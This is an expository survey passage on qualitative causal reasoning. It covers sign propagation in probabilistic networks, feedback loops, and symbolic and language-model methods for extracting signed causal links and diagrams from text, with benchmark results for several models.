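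Knowing how strong the influences are does not help when the sign of a link itself reverses. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2003), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, give the made-up example of a training session that makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse, so the link from training to well-being has the sign "?". But if we think a particular person has a 40% chance of being fit, their probability of feeling well is 0.39 with training and 0.51 without it, so the effect is negative. The paper then gives the link the situational sign "−", which holds only given what we currently know.

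The situational sign needs checking whenever that state changes. Training and fitness have a positive additive synergy, so the sign stays - if new evidence makes the person less likely to be fit. Evidence of greater fitness could reverse it. In this example the effect turns positive once the probability of being fit passes about 67%, but a program without the numbers can't detect that point, so it has to reset the sign to ?. If we learn for certain whether the person is fit, the sign becomes + for a fit person and - for an unfit one. The experts have to supply the present sign of each reversing link and the signs of the synergies, and it helps if they can also name the quantities that cause the reversal.

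Finally, numbers can replace some of the signs. In *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2002), Renooij and van der Gaag turn each sign into an interval for the change in probability. A + becomes 0 to 1, a - becomes -1 to 0, and a ? becomes -1 to 1. For parallel paths, the lower bounds are added together, and so are the upper bounds. Suppose the typhoid path changes the probability of diarrhoea by between -0.20 and -0.10, and the bacteria path by between 0 and 0.05. The total change is between -0.20 and -0.05, so the sign is negative. If the bacteria path could add as much as 0.15, the total would run from -0.20 to 0.05 and the sign would still be ?. Experts can fill in the probabilities one node at a time and check after each one which questions the network can already answer.

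Liu and Wellman instead start with a network whose probabilities are all known. Their method tries the signs first. If they don't settle the answer, it does the exact arithmetic one node at a time until they do. They tested it on randomly generated ten-node networks, 10,000 in each of four settings. On average, it needed 70-73% of the node-by-node steps of a full calculation in the sparser networks and about 85% in the denser ones.

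That is a modest saving, and someone still has to supply every probability. Liu and Wellman thought this kind of problem was perhaps the main reason practical applications had made little use of qualitative methods. If people have to specify a full numerical model as a fallback, they may as well use it for everything.

### When the arrows form a loop

Qualitative probabilistic networks can't contain loops, but many real systems do. Suppose a high grain price leads farmers to plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price the following year. If a lasting increase in demand pushes the price up, a single pass along the arrows gives + for the price, + for planting, and - for the price again. Adding the + and the - gives ?.

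The trouble is that the outcome depends on the strength of the farmers' response as well as its sign. Let the extra demand push the price up by 1 every year, and let each year's harvest cancel some multiple of the previous year's price rise. The price, measured from its old level, then develops like this:

| Share of last year's rise that the harvest cancels | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
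| half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| double | 1 | -1 | 3 | -5 |

All three rows have the same signs, but the price settles at about 0.67 above its old level in the first, alternates forever in the second, and swings more and more widely in the third.

To handle a loop, a program has to go round it repeatedly. One way to do this is with a fuzzy cognitive map, a signed causal diagram whose links have weights from -1 to 1 and whose nodes have values from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). *Beyond DAGs* (Osoba and Kosko, 2019) explains the simplest version, in which nodes are either on or off and all weights are -1, 0 or 1. At each step, the program adds up the weights of the links into a node from nodes that are on. The node is on in the next step if the total is above zero, and off otherwise.

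Their example is a group of dolphins that meets a shark. The map has five nodes: clustering together, fatigue, rest, threat and running away. It starts with only the threat on:

| On now | Totals for the next step | On next |
|---|---|---|
| threat | clustering +1, running +1, rest -1 | clustering, running |
| clustering, running | fatigue +2, threat -2, clustering -1 | fatigue |
| fatigue | rest +1, running -1 | rest |
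| rest | threat +1, fatigue -1, running -1 | threat |

The fourth step leads back to the first, so the map predicts a cycle in which the dolphins flee, tire and rest, and the resting dolphins attract another shark. A map like this, with on/off nodes that all update at once, always ends in either a cycle or a state that no longer changes.

Osoba and Kosko argue that signs are easier to obtain than strengths, because experts agree more readily on a link's sign than on its weight. Maps from different experts are also easy to combine by averaging their weights. Networks that forbid loops are harder to merge, since one expert may draw an arrow from A to B and another from B to A. However, it is difficult to work out what could have led to a given outcome, because a user may have to try many starting states.

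The map gives a definite answer where signs alone would give ?, but only because it assumes a weight for every link. Osoba and Kosko also run the example with a shark that keeps chasing, so the threat is always on. The dolphins then go through a three-step cycle in which rest never turns on, because fatigue adds 1 to the total for rest and the threat subtracts 1, leaving zero. If the threat's weight were -0.5, the total would be 0.5 and the tired dolphins would rest during the chase, even though every sign in the map would be the same.

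## How are these relations extracted from a sentence?

The programs in the last two sections start from quantities, links and signs that a person has written down. But most causal knowledge exists only in ordinary sentences, so a program has to extract all three from the text. From "more pollutants mean poorer air quality", it should extract two quantities, the amount of pollutants and the quality of the air, and a negative link from the first to the second.

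That sentence is one of the rules in QuaRTz, the question set from section 1. Its relation is easy to extract because the sentence more or less names both quantities and contains only one link.

### What makes extraction hard

Sentences often imply a quantity without naming it. In the example from section 1, "When particles move more slowly, temperature is lower and an object feels cooler", only temperature appears by name. "Slowly" refers to speed, and "cooler" refers to temperature again. A program that treated every comparison as a new quantity would find three quantities instead of two. The same adjective can also refer to different quantities. A warmer soup has a higher temperature, but a warmer coat usually doesn't. Forbus and Hinrichs, in *Unifying Instance-level and Type-level QP Frames for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), give the example "John is fast", which their program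 interprets as either a high speed or a short time.

A sentence can also contain several causes. "Water density increases as salinity and pressure increase, or as temperature decreases" has three, with a + sign for salinity and pressure and a - sign for temperature. A sentence can also mention an effect before its cause. In another QuaRTz sentence, cooling a gas makes its particles move more slowly because they have less energy. The text mentions speed first, although the drop in energy causes the drop in speed.

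Some comparisons are only implied. "My package is heavier" compares the package with another one, which may be mentioned in a different sentence or not at all. "Heat flows from the hot brick to the cool room" has no comparative word, but readers can infer that the brick has the higher temperature.

Some sentences don't give the sign of the relation. Forbus and Hinrichs's program assigns a positive sign to "Production depends on population," a rule about a strategy game. "Production depends on tax rate" has the same form, but its sign could easily be negative. The reader also has to know which population counts, because in that game both cities and civilizations have one.

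### Frames and the rules that fill them

The symbolic approach to extraction relies on frames. A frame is like a form with named blanks, called slots, which a program fills in from the text. Linguists were already describing word meanings this way, notably in FrameNet, a project based in Berkeley. Kuehne and Forbus (2002), in *Qualitative physics as a component in natural language semantics*, designed frames for the parts of qualitative process theory. These are the main ones for our purposes:

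| Frame | Slots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | the object, the type of quantity; optionally a value, a unit and the direction of change | "the temperature of the brick": object = brick, type = temperature |
| Ordinal (a comparison) | two quantities and the relation between them | "hot brick" and "cool room": brick's temperature > room's temperature |
| Influence | effect, cause, sign | "As the air temperature goes up, the relative humidity goes down": effect = humidity, cause = air temperature, sign = - |

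An influence frame also records whether the influence is direct or a proportionality, as distinguished in section 2. "Most water in the air comes from evaporation" describes a direct influence, because evaporation keeps adding water. Some wording, such as "X affects Y", fits both kinds, so in Forbus and Hinrichs's version of the frames a program can leave the slot for the kind of influence empty.

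Being able to leave slots empty is useful because texts spread information across sentences. "Heat flows from the hot brick" and "Heat flows to the cool ground" may well describe the same flow, and a program has to connect them before it can fill in both the source and the destination.

Kuehne built a working program around these frames for a doctoral thesis in 2004. Kuehne and Forbus, in *Capturing QP-relevant Information from Natural Language Text*, describe how it handles a paragraph:

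1. A person rewrites the text in a restricted English that has fewer ambiguous constructions.
2. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, lists the possible structures.
3. The program chooses a meaning for each word. "Hot" could mean having a high temperature, spicy or good-looking, and the program prefers temperature because that is a type of quantity.
4. Rules build the frames. For "the temperature of the brick", the rule is that if one thing belongs to another and is a type of quantity, the program creates a quantity frame for it.

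They tested it on a dozen paragraphs, including one about water flowing between two cylinders joined by a pipe. The program correctly extracted a positive link from the pressure in the first cylinder to the flow rate and a negative link from the pressure in the second. Most of the result matched a model written by hand. However, the program left the pipe out of the list of things that take part in the flow. The text doesn't say that the flow requires the pipe, though human readers unconsciously assume it does.

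Vocabulary was a bigger obstacle. Kuehne and Forbus checked the words in part of *Sun Up to Sun Down*, a popular book on solar energy. The parser's dictionary lacked only 2.8% of them, but the knowledge base had no information about the meaning of 49% of the text's 2,062 root words.

The other weakness of grammatical patterns was that they matched only phrasings that someone had thought of in advance. McFate, Forbus and Hinrichs tried a more flexible method in *Using Narrative Function to Extract Qualitative Information from Natural Language Texts* (2014). Their program starts from what a sentence might contribute to the text, such as introducing a quantity or an influence, and searches for an interpretation of the words that makes that contribution. It ranks interpretations that contain qualitative information higher. In "The temperature of the boiler is increasing", the word "temperature"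 could mean a fever, as in "The child has a temperature". Reading it as a measurement gives a quantity for the boiler, so the program selects that reading.

The rules also cover quantities that are only implied. For example, "the steam in the boiler" often refers to the amount of steam. The rule for this pattern requires the thing inside to be a chemical substance, which excludes sentences with similar grammar, such as "I am in a state of shock."

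McFate and colleagues tested the program on nine paragraphs of the solar-energy book, with the grammar simplified but most of the vocabulary intact. Human annotators had marked 144 frames. The program built 65 of them correctly and another 23 that were wrong, incomplete or superfluous, for a precision of 0.74 (65/88) and a recall of 0.45 (65/144). It had trouble with sentences like "You can buy heat from a gas company." A purchase involves two transfers, so failing on one such sentence loses several frames.

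Partial extraction can still be useful. In the same paper, McFate and colleagues tested a program that plays Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building a civilization. They had it read six sentences of advice, such as "Adding a university in a city increases its science output", and compared it with a copy that had not read them. Over ten games of 100 turns, the advice produced a statistically significant increase in science output. Population also grew faster, but not quite significantly.

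### Learning from labelled sentences

Writing rules takes experts and a lot of time. Friedman and colleagues instead trained a neural network, SpEAR, on sentences that a person had labelled. They built it on a version of BERT (the language model from section 1) that other researchers had adapted to scientific text.

The labels mark six types of phrase. In "Movement restriction greatly reduced the number of infections from 5 February onwards", movement restriction and the number of infections are factors, the variables in the claim. "Reduced" is an association, "greatly" is a magnitude, and the date is a qualifier. The other two types are evidence (a study or a method) and phrases that show how firmly the writer believes the claim. Further labels mark features of an association, such as whether it is causal or involves an increase or a decrease. The network classifies every run of words up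 to a certain length as one of the six types or none. It then predicts whether a link connects each pair of phrases it has found. Two of the possible links are q+ and q-, which run from cause to effect here, so this sentence should give a q- from movement restriction to infections.

The 2021 version used 515 sentences from social science, medical abstracts and papers on COVID-19, with 51 of them set aside for testing. Friedman, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *From Unstructured Text to Causal Knowledge Graphs*, extended the set to 901 sentences and averaged the results over five runs, each tested on 100 sentences. The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

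| What the network had to find | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| phrases of all six types | 89.56 | 89.59 |
| q+ links | 65.12 | 70.32 |
| q- links | 70.59 | 62.50 |

The fall for q- probably doesn't mean that more data made the network worse. The first test had only 51 sentences, probably with about 14 negative links at most, so a couple of answers could move the score by several points. The 2022 figures, which are more reliable, show that the network found only 54% of the negative links. The two factors in a link are often far apart in the sentence, and the data contained fewer than half as many negative links as positive ones. A link also counts as correct only if the network identified both ends correctly.

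SpEAR's q+ is looser than a qualitative proportionality because it can connect any two phrases, whether or not they are quantities. Friedman and colleagues discuss the statement that smoking is associated with a higher risk of lung disease. "Smoking" could mean a frequency, a likelihood or a single cigarette, and the network doesn't specify which. A program that multiplies signs could still follow the link, but it couldn't identify what had increased.

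Extraction also picks up the writer's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Friedman and colleagues applied the method to texts about maternal and child health in West Africa. In a demonstration that mixed SpEAR's output with human labels, they traced links from what a mother eats to her baby's health. One link runs from eating mango to diarrhoea in the baby. This is a common belief in the region without scientific support, but it appears in the graph as the same kind of q+ link as an established fact would.

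### A language model working with a parser

Later language models can extract relations when given a few examples in a prompt, rather than hundreds of labelled sentences. In October 2025, Lian and Forbus compared such a model with a symbolic system, the language component of Companion, and with combinations of the two. Companion is a long-running research program at Northwestern University. Nakos and Forbus, in *Using Large Language Models in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2023), describe its goal as understanding how to create "human-like software social organisms", which must be able to read and hold conversations.

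Companion uses a parser, rules of the kind that McFate and colleagues developed, and NextKB, the knowledge base from section 2. NextKB also includes lexicon entries, which connect words to meanings. The entry for "cooler" contains roughly this:

- the word introduces a comparison between two things
- the quantity they differ in is temperature
- the relation is "less than"

The parser uses the sentence's grammar to identify the two things being compared. In "an object feels cooler", it identifies the object but leaves the second thing blank, because the sentence doesn't say what the object is cooler than.

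Lian and Forbus use a symbolic system to interpret sentences, and a language model only to rephrase them and help add lexicon entries. They argue against training a language model to write its output directly in NextKB's terms because NextKB is so large that the training would need a huge number of examples. The knowledge base also keeps changing, and people can inspect and correct a symbolic system more easily than a language model. The language model they used was Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in December 2024. They chose it partly because larger models tended to add irrelevant comments to their answers.

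Rephrasing replaces some of the simplification that people did by hand in the earlier tests. The prompt specifies a fixed sentence structure, in which one thing is more or less something than another. The sentence about cooling a gas became "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles", plus a similar sentence about the particles having less energy. The English is clumsy, but the structure is simple and the comparison is explicit. The rephrasing also loses information, because in the original the particles slow down *because* they have less energy, and neither new sentence connects energy with speed.

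To add lexicon entries, the system works through the comparative adjectives one at a time:

1. Phi-4 rephrases the sentence, and Companion picks out the comparative adjectives.
2. Companion looks up each adjective and keeps any entries that describe a comparison. Phi-4 then has to decide whether the quantity in the entry fits the sentence.
3. If no entry fits, Companion tries the root form of the word. "Denser" has no suitable entry, for example, but "dense" already has a connection to density.
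4. If that fails, Phi-4 supplies a word with the opposite meaning, and Companion looks up that word and then its root form. For "closer" it can try "farther" and then "far", which lead to distance.
5. Phi-4 gives the sign, and Companion stores the new entry.

A system has to determine the sign separately from the quantity because words with opposite meanings can refer to the same quantity. For example, "closer" and "farther" both refer to distance, but "closer" means less of it.

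Deciding whether a quantity fits the sentence takes some understanding of the context. For "If the current passing through the circuit breaker increases, the electromagnet becomes stronger", the knowledge base lists effectiveness, expertise and physical strength as possible meanings of "strong", and Phi-4 should accept only physical strength. Lian and Forbus also tried choosing by measuring the similarity between numerical representations of the sentence and each candidate, but this worked much less well than asking Phi-4.

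The system went through 282 rule sentences from the QuaRTz training questions and added 28 entries, all of which Lian and Forbus considered reasonable. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, similarly use language models to fill gaps in their symbolic system's knowledge. Their program also automatically checks each proposed entry against the constraints of its knowledge base.

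### Three scores for an extracted sentence

Lian and Forbus then tested five set-ups on 81 new rule sentences from the QuaRTz test questions: Companion alone, Companion with the new lexicon entries, Companion with rephrasing, Companion with both, and Phi-4 alone with a few examples in its prompt. The correct answer for a sentence is a list of quantities, each with the sign of its change. They used three scores:

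- *Quantity coverage* is the share of the correct quantities that the system found. An exact match counts as 1, a related quantity as 0.5 and anything else as 0.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of the matched quantities that have the right sign, with the same weights. It leaves out sentences in which the system matched nothing.
- The *overall* score gives half of a quantity's credit for finding it and the other half for also getting its sign right.

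The paper's example is a sentence about squeezing a gas into a smaller volume, which leaves the particles less space to move. The correct answer is volume (−) and space (−), where the minus sign marks a decrease. If a system returns volume (−) and size (−), volume scores 1 as an exact match and size scores 0.5 as a related quantity, so coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Both signs are right, so sign accuracy is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. The overall score is (1.5 + 1.5) / (2 × 2) = 0.75.

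If the system had returned size + instead, coverage would still be 0.75, but sign accuracy would fall to 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 and the overall score to (1.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. The overall score is fairly lenient, since a system that found every quantity but got every sign wrong would still score 0.5.

These are the averages over the test sentences, multiplied by 100:

| System | Quantity coverage | Sign accuracy | Overall |
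|---|---|---|---|
| Companion alone | 16.05 | 90.00 | 11.78 |
| Companion + new lexicon entries | 22.33 | 91.05 | 17.44 |
| Companion + rephrasing | 26.60 | 94.44 | 22.62 |
| Companion + both | 34.67 | 90.76 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 95.21 | 87.88 |

Phi-4 alone did far better than any combination. Sign accuracy is at least 90 for every system, so nearly all of the difference comes from finding the quantities. McFate and colleagues found the same weakness in 2014. The sign scores are not quite comparable, because Companion's comes only from sentences where it found something, and those are probably the easier ones. Its coverage of 16.05 is equivalent to finding every quantity in 13 of the 81 sentences and none in the others.

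Some of the overall scores in the table don't match the formula, which for a single sentence is coverage × (1 + sign accuracy) / 2. Applied to the averages, it gives about 15.2 for Companion alone, not the reported 11.78, and about 33.1 for the best combination, not 30.90. For Phi-4 it gives 87.7, close to the reported 87.88. Averaging over sentences can cause small differences, but probably not the gap of more than three points for Companion alone. Lian and Forbus don't explain the discrepancy. The ranking of the systems is the same either way.

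### How good is the case for the combined system?

Companion's overall score rose from 11.78 with rules alone to 30.90 with Phi-4's help. Lian and Forbus hope that further work will bring it close to Phi-4's own performance. Some of the obstacles look fixable. For example, the procedure for adding lexicon entries covers adjectives such as "denser", but not "more", "less" or "higher" before a noun, as in "more energy", which is a very common kind of phrase in QuaRTz. Phi-4's rephrasing can also distort sentences that were already easy for Companion. It turned "More people need more resources" into "People that are more in number need more resources than people".

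Other failures are harder to fix by adding entries. One sentence explains that friction speeds up the molecules on rubbing surfaces, which gives them more energy and makes the surfaces warmer. Phi-4 simplified this to a comparison of energy between rubbed and unrubbed surfaces, dropping speed and temperature, but the result was still too complicated for Companion's rules.

Lian and Forbus argue for keeping the symbolic system partly because of Phi-4's errors. Their main example is the sentence "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster." Phi-4 gave the cause as convection, which is a process, not a quantity. According to Lian and Forbus, the correct cause is the age of the Earth, and Phi-4 merely picked out words that often occur with "faster".

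That seems too harsh. In the sentence, faster convection makes plate tectonics faster, so the natural answer is the *speed* of convection. "Early Earth" names one of the two situations being compared, like the snow and the ice in section 2. Phi-4 was wrong to leave out "speed", but its answer was closer to the meaning of the sentence than the official one. "Speed of convection" would probably have earned no credit under this scoring either.

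The other errors mostly concern format. For a sentence about rock layers, Phi-4 gave age and depth as the quantities but left out the sign for depth. Another sentence said that gentle slopes slow the flow of water, reduce erosion and leave more water for plants. Phi-4 merged these three effects into the single label "speed-erosion-availability-water" but still gave three correct signs. A short program that checks whether every quantity has exactly one sign would catch both errors and could prompt the model to try again.

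A stronger argument for the symbolic system is that Phi-4's labels often don't match anything in the knowledge base. A reasoning program can use a link only if both ends are quantities it recognises, and it has no rules about "speed-plate-tectonics". When Companion produces output, it already uses the right terms. But translating Phi-4's labels into NextKB terms might be easier than teaching Companion to parse more sentences. None of the five set-ups tried translating the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which way of dividing the work is better.

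Lian and Forbus also suspect that Phi-4 saw QuaRTz during training, since the questions have been on the web since 2019. This may have inflated its score, especially if it also saw the dataset's labels for the properties that each question compares. The combined systems also use Phi-4, so they may have benefited too. It would be surprising if memorization accounted for a gap of 57 points, but only a test on newly written sentences could rule that out.

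The scores also measure only how many of the correct quantities a system finds, with no penalty for extra ones. A system that answered the gas sentence with volume -, space -, pressure + and temperature + would get full marks, even though the sentence mentions neither pressure nor temperature. Without a precision score like the one McFate and colleagues reported, we can't tell whether Phi-4 or Companion benefits more from the lack of a penalty.

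The scores also ignore which quantity is the cause. Phi-4 labels causes and effects, but Companion outputs only quantities and signs, such as speed - and temperature -. A program can tell from this list that the two move in the same direction, but not which one drives the other. Lian and Forbus focused on comparisons in this experiment and left most of the work on influence frames for later. So even Phi-4's 87.88 measures only how well it finds the quantities in a sentence and how they change, not how often it extracts a complete causal link.

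Lian and Forbus have since written another paper, *Cooperative LLM-Symbolic NLU for Qualitative Process Frame Generation*, which is on the International Workshop on Qualitative Reasoning's *List of accepted papers* (2026).

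## Can language models turn a whole passage into a signed causal diagram?

Texts that explain how something works usually spread their causal links over several sentences. To turn such a text into one diagram, a program has to find the links, recognise the same quantity under different names, and join the links together. Researchers have tested this mainly in system dynamics, which studies how feedback makes populations, markets or epidemics grow, stabilise or oscillate. Practitioners often begin with a causal loop diagram, a signed causal diagram that contains feedback. The diagram lets the people involved in a problem compare their beliefs about its causes before anyone builds a numerical simulation.

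### From a passage to a diagram

Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *From text to map*, use a short passage about chickens from a textbook by John Sterman. More chickens lay more eggs, which hatch into more chickens. More chickens also attempt more road crossings, and if there is traffic, more crossings mean fewer chickens. The passage has three quantities and four links:

| Cause | Effect | Sign |
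|---|---|---|
| chickens | eggs | + |
| eggs | chickens | + |
| chickens | road crossings | + |
| road crossings | chickens | - |

These links form two loops. In the egg loop, more chickens lay more eggs, which hatch into still more chickens. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies any change. In the road loop, more chickens make more crossings, which bring the number of chickens back down. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change. Multiplying the signs around a loop, as along a chain, gives + for a reinforcing loop and - for a balancing one.

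A reinforcing loop can also make quantities fall. If a fox kills half the flock, the remaining hens lay fewer eggs, and fewer chickens hatch. The link from chickens to eggs is still marked +. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, report that this confuses many students, who don't expect a plus sign when both quantities are falling. Some teachers therefore write S for "same" and O for "opposite" instead.

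The link from eggs to chickens is a direct influence, like the one from the tap to the bathtub in section 2, so fewer eggs only slow the flock's growth. Causal loop diagrams use the same + for direct influences and proportionalities, while the stock-and-flow diagrams that modellers draw for simulations distinguish the two.

One wrong sign turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one, or the reverse. If a program put a + on the link from road crossings to chickens, the road loop would become reinforcing, and the diagram would imply that crossing roads helps the flock grow.

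Hosseinichimeh and colleagues found a sign error in SD Bot, their program for drawing these diagrams with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In a passage by Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, new orders add to a firm's backlog, which lengthens the delivery delay. The delay makes the product less attractive, and orders fall. The signs are +, +, - and +, so the loop is balancing. An early version of SD Bot put a - on the link from attractiveness to orders because of the words "less" and "reduces". With two minus links the loop becomes reinforcing, which would mean that longer delays increase orders. The program now checks each link by testing four possibilities against the text, in which raising or lowering the cause raises or lowers the effect.

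SD Bot was tested on 20 passages from system dynamics publications, each with a published diagram. It found 59% of the links on average, but this fell from 79% in the five smallest diagrams (4 to 6 links) to 45% in the five largest (18 to 23 links). Some passages don't mention every link in the published diagram, so nobody could have scored 100% from the text alone.

A second test used 30 written answers in which non-experts explained an environmental problem. SD Bot found 56% of the links that human modellers had identified. It agreed with the modellers about loops in 25 of the 30 answers, but a program that always answered "no loops" would have done equally well, because the modellers found none in 25 answers. SD Bot matched the modellers on only two of the five answers that contained loops.

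### Tests with invented words

A published diagram is an unreliable answer key because the passage may support other diagrams. Schoenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the diagram. Their program connects invented nouns, such as "frimbulators" and "whatajigs", with signed links, then writes one sentence for each link, like "The more frimbulators there are, the more whatajigs there are." Each passage has exactly one correct diagram, and because the nouns are invented, a language model can't rely on what it already knows.

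Four of the 24 test passages contain a single link, 14 contain one loop of two to eight quantities, and six contain two to five overlapping loops. The sentences describing a loop alternate between starting with an increase and starting with a decrease. A language model passes only if it returns every link with the right sign and adds no others.

Another 18 tests check whether a model follows instructions. The model has to explain the American Revolution or road rage under a constraint, such as using at least eight feedback loops or no more than five quantities. These tests don't check whether the causal links are true.

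Schoenberg and colleagues published results for 11 models in March 2025:

| Model | Passages right (of 24) | Failures with only wrong signs | Other failures | Instructions followed (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 24 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| o1 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 22 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 21 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
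| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

GPT-4o found every link in all 24 passages. All 14 of its failures came from marking positive links as negative when the sentence described a decrease, as in "the fewer frimbulators, the fewer whatajigs". Such sentences also confuse students.

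Such errors can change a loop's type. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite turned a reinforcing loop of two quantities into a balancing one by getting one sign wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash got two signs wrong in a balancing loop of six quantities, but the loop stayed balancing because the errors cancelled out.

GPT-4o mini followed 13 of the 18 instructions but diagrammed only one passage correctly, so a diagram of the requested size may still have wrong links. Across all models, 40 of the 66 failures to follow instructions were diagrams with too few feedback loops.

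### Results from 2026

Sara Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) have since extended these tests in *BEAMS*, which describes 53 tests for causal loop diagrams, including the original 42. In eight of the new tests, a language model has to add links to an existing diagram of invented quantities without changing the rest. In the other three, it reads a short background text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and has to include the quantities and links that experts consider essential, but it isn't penalized for extra links.

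Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, used the same 53 tests in April to compare cloud models, which run on a company's servers, with local models, which anyone can download and run. The local models ran on a desktop Mac with 512 GB of memory. The ranking covers eight cloud models and five local ones. The table combines some of these scores with those that Metcalf and Schoenberg published in May for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models:

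| Model | Invented passages (of 24) | Adding links (of 8) | Real situations (of 3) | Instructions (of 18) | Total (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 24 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 38 |
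| Kimi K2.5 (local) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.5 (local) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 34 |
| GLM-5 (local) | 15 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 32 |

So by early 2026 the better models, including some local ones, could reliably extract a diagram from plain sentences that state every link. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest in Leitch's ranking, got only about half of the invented passages right.

No model did well on the real situations. Three tests are too few to rank the models, and the scoring is strict, since one missing link or wrong sign fails a whole group of required links. A background text may also leave out a link that experts consider essential, so the model has to supply it from its own knowledge. Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to describe the quantities and suspected loops in detail, which reduces the task to extracting links from the text.

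The newest and most expensive models were not consistently the best. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest that these models may "overthink", but they haven't tested this. A gap of two or three tests between models could also be due to chance. Metcalf and Schoenberg presented the same scores at a conference in July 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

Both papers also cover tests in which a model discusses a finished simulation with its user:

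| Task | Seven cloud models (Metcalf and Schoenberg) | Four local models (Leitch) |
|---|---|---|
| explain why the simulation behaves as it does | 50-83% | 0-75% |
| suggest steps for building a simulation | 50-100% | 0-100% |
| find and explain errors in a simulation | 71-100% | 0-50% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting 16 of 17 discussion tests right. The local models scored low on finding errors partly because some of them ran out of memory on these tests' very long prompts.

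### Do reasoning and compression matter?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Leitch concludes that whether a model does this is the best predictor of its performance, but the evidence is mixed. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, was the best local model, but o4-mini, the only cloud model Leitch classes as a reasoning model, scored lowest in the cloud group. The classification is also doubtful, because it counts GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as non-reasoning models, although both can reason internally before answering. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4.5 got every passage right without a reasoning chain, while the 32B version of DeepSeek R1 used a reasoning chain and got only four right.

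Settings had a clearer effect. Kimi K2.5 passed 64% of the tests when its prompt contained worked examples and 77% without them. Leitch thinks the model copied the causal pattern of the examples. GLM-5's pass rate fell from 57% to 34% when Leitch raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, from 0 to 0.3.

Compression stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits so it can run on a smaller computer. Qwen 3.5 scored 62% at both 4 and 6 bits under matched settings. This suggests that going from 6 to 4 bits loses little accuracy, but Leitch tested no uncompressed local models, so the total loss from compression is unknown. The two versions also ran on different software, which mattered a lot because one program didn't apply the requested output format, and every answer failed until Leitch spelled out the format in the prompt.

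### Which errors are most common?

The most common error on the invented passages of 2025 was a wrong sign. Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only wrong signs, 44 combined several kinds of error, 17 involved only invented links, and 2 involved only missing links. Naming errors were not counted separately. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite named a quantity "Fewer Frimbulators", the scoring program counted one invented link and one missing link. There were no format errors because the software forced the models to answer in a valid format.

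In the 2026 tests, most of the errors Leitch describes involve links. When local models had to extend a diagram, they often dropped existing links and invented new ones that closed a loop. When the instructions set a maximum size, local models added unwanted links 49% of the time and cloud models 33%.

Links are also the main difficulty in ordinary stories. *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling* (Botello, Llinas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three stories from a 1998 textbook, with five prompts for each. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o found every quantity in the textbook's diagrams, but its F1 scores for links were only 0.46, 0.21 and 0.17 on the three stories. The researchers also rated the 15 diagrams themselves. All 15 got full marks for their signs, but only four did for overall structure.

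With the most detailed prompt, which defined the recurring patterns that the stories illustrate, GPT-4o reproduced one textbook diagram exactly. The definitions describe the loops in each pattern, so the prompt contained part of the answer.

### Comparing diagrams with different names

Some link scores are low because of how links are scored. In one textbook story, a business borrows to cover a shortage of cash, and the interest then makes the shortage worse. With one prompt, GPT-4o named the quantity "cash availability" instead of a shortage. This reversed the sign of every link into or out of that quantity, and only 25% of the textbook's links matched. The diagram was still sound, because a loop enters a quantity by one link and leaves by another, and reversing both signs leaves their product unchanged. Similarly, replacing "chickens" with "shortage of chickens" gives the egg loop two minus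 links, but the loop is still reinforcing.

Botello and colleagues therefore also compare the number of loops. For each type of loop, they divide the error in the count by the correct count and subtract the result from 1. The final score is the average for the two types. If the textbook has one loop of each type and the model draws three reinforcing loops and one balancing loop, the score is (-1 + 1) / 2 = 0. The cash availability diagram scored 1, the maximum. However, the chicken diagram would also score 1 as an answer to the borrowing story, since it has one loop of each type.

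A program also has to decide which names mean the same thing. The usual method turns each name into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (Liu, Yang and Jalali, 2025) tests this on a small diagram about schools. Changing "student enrollment" to "student demand" gave a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical. Changing it to "number of ice creams" still gave 0.73, perhaps because the diagram's other name stayed the same. A measure that counts shared word sequences gave "student demand" only 0.29.

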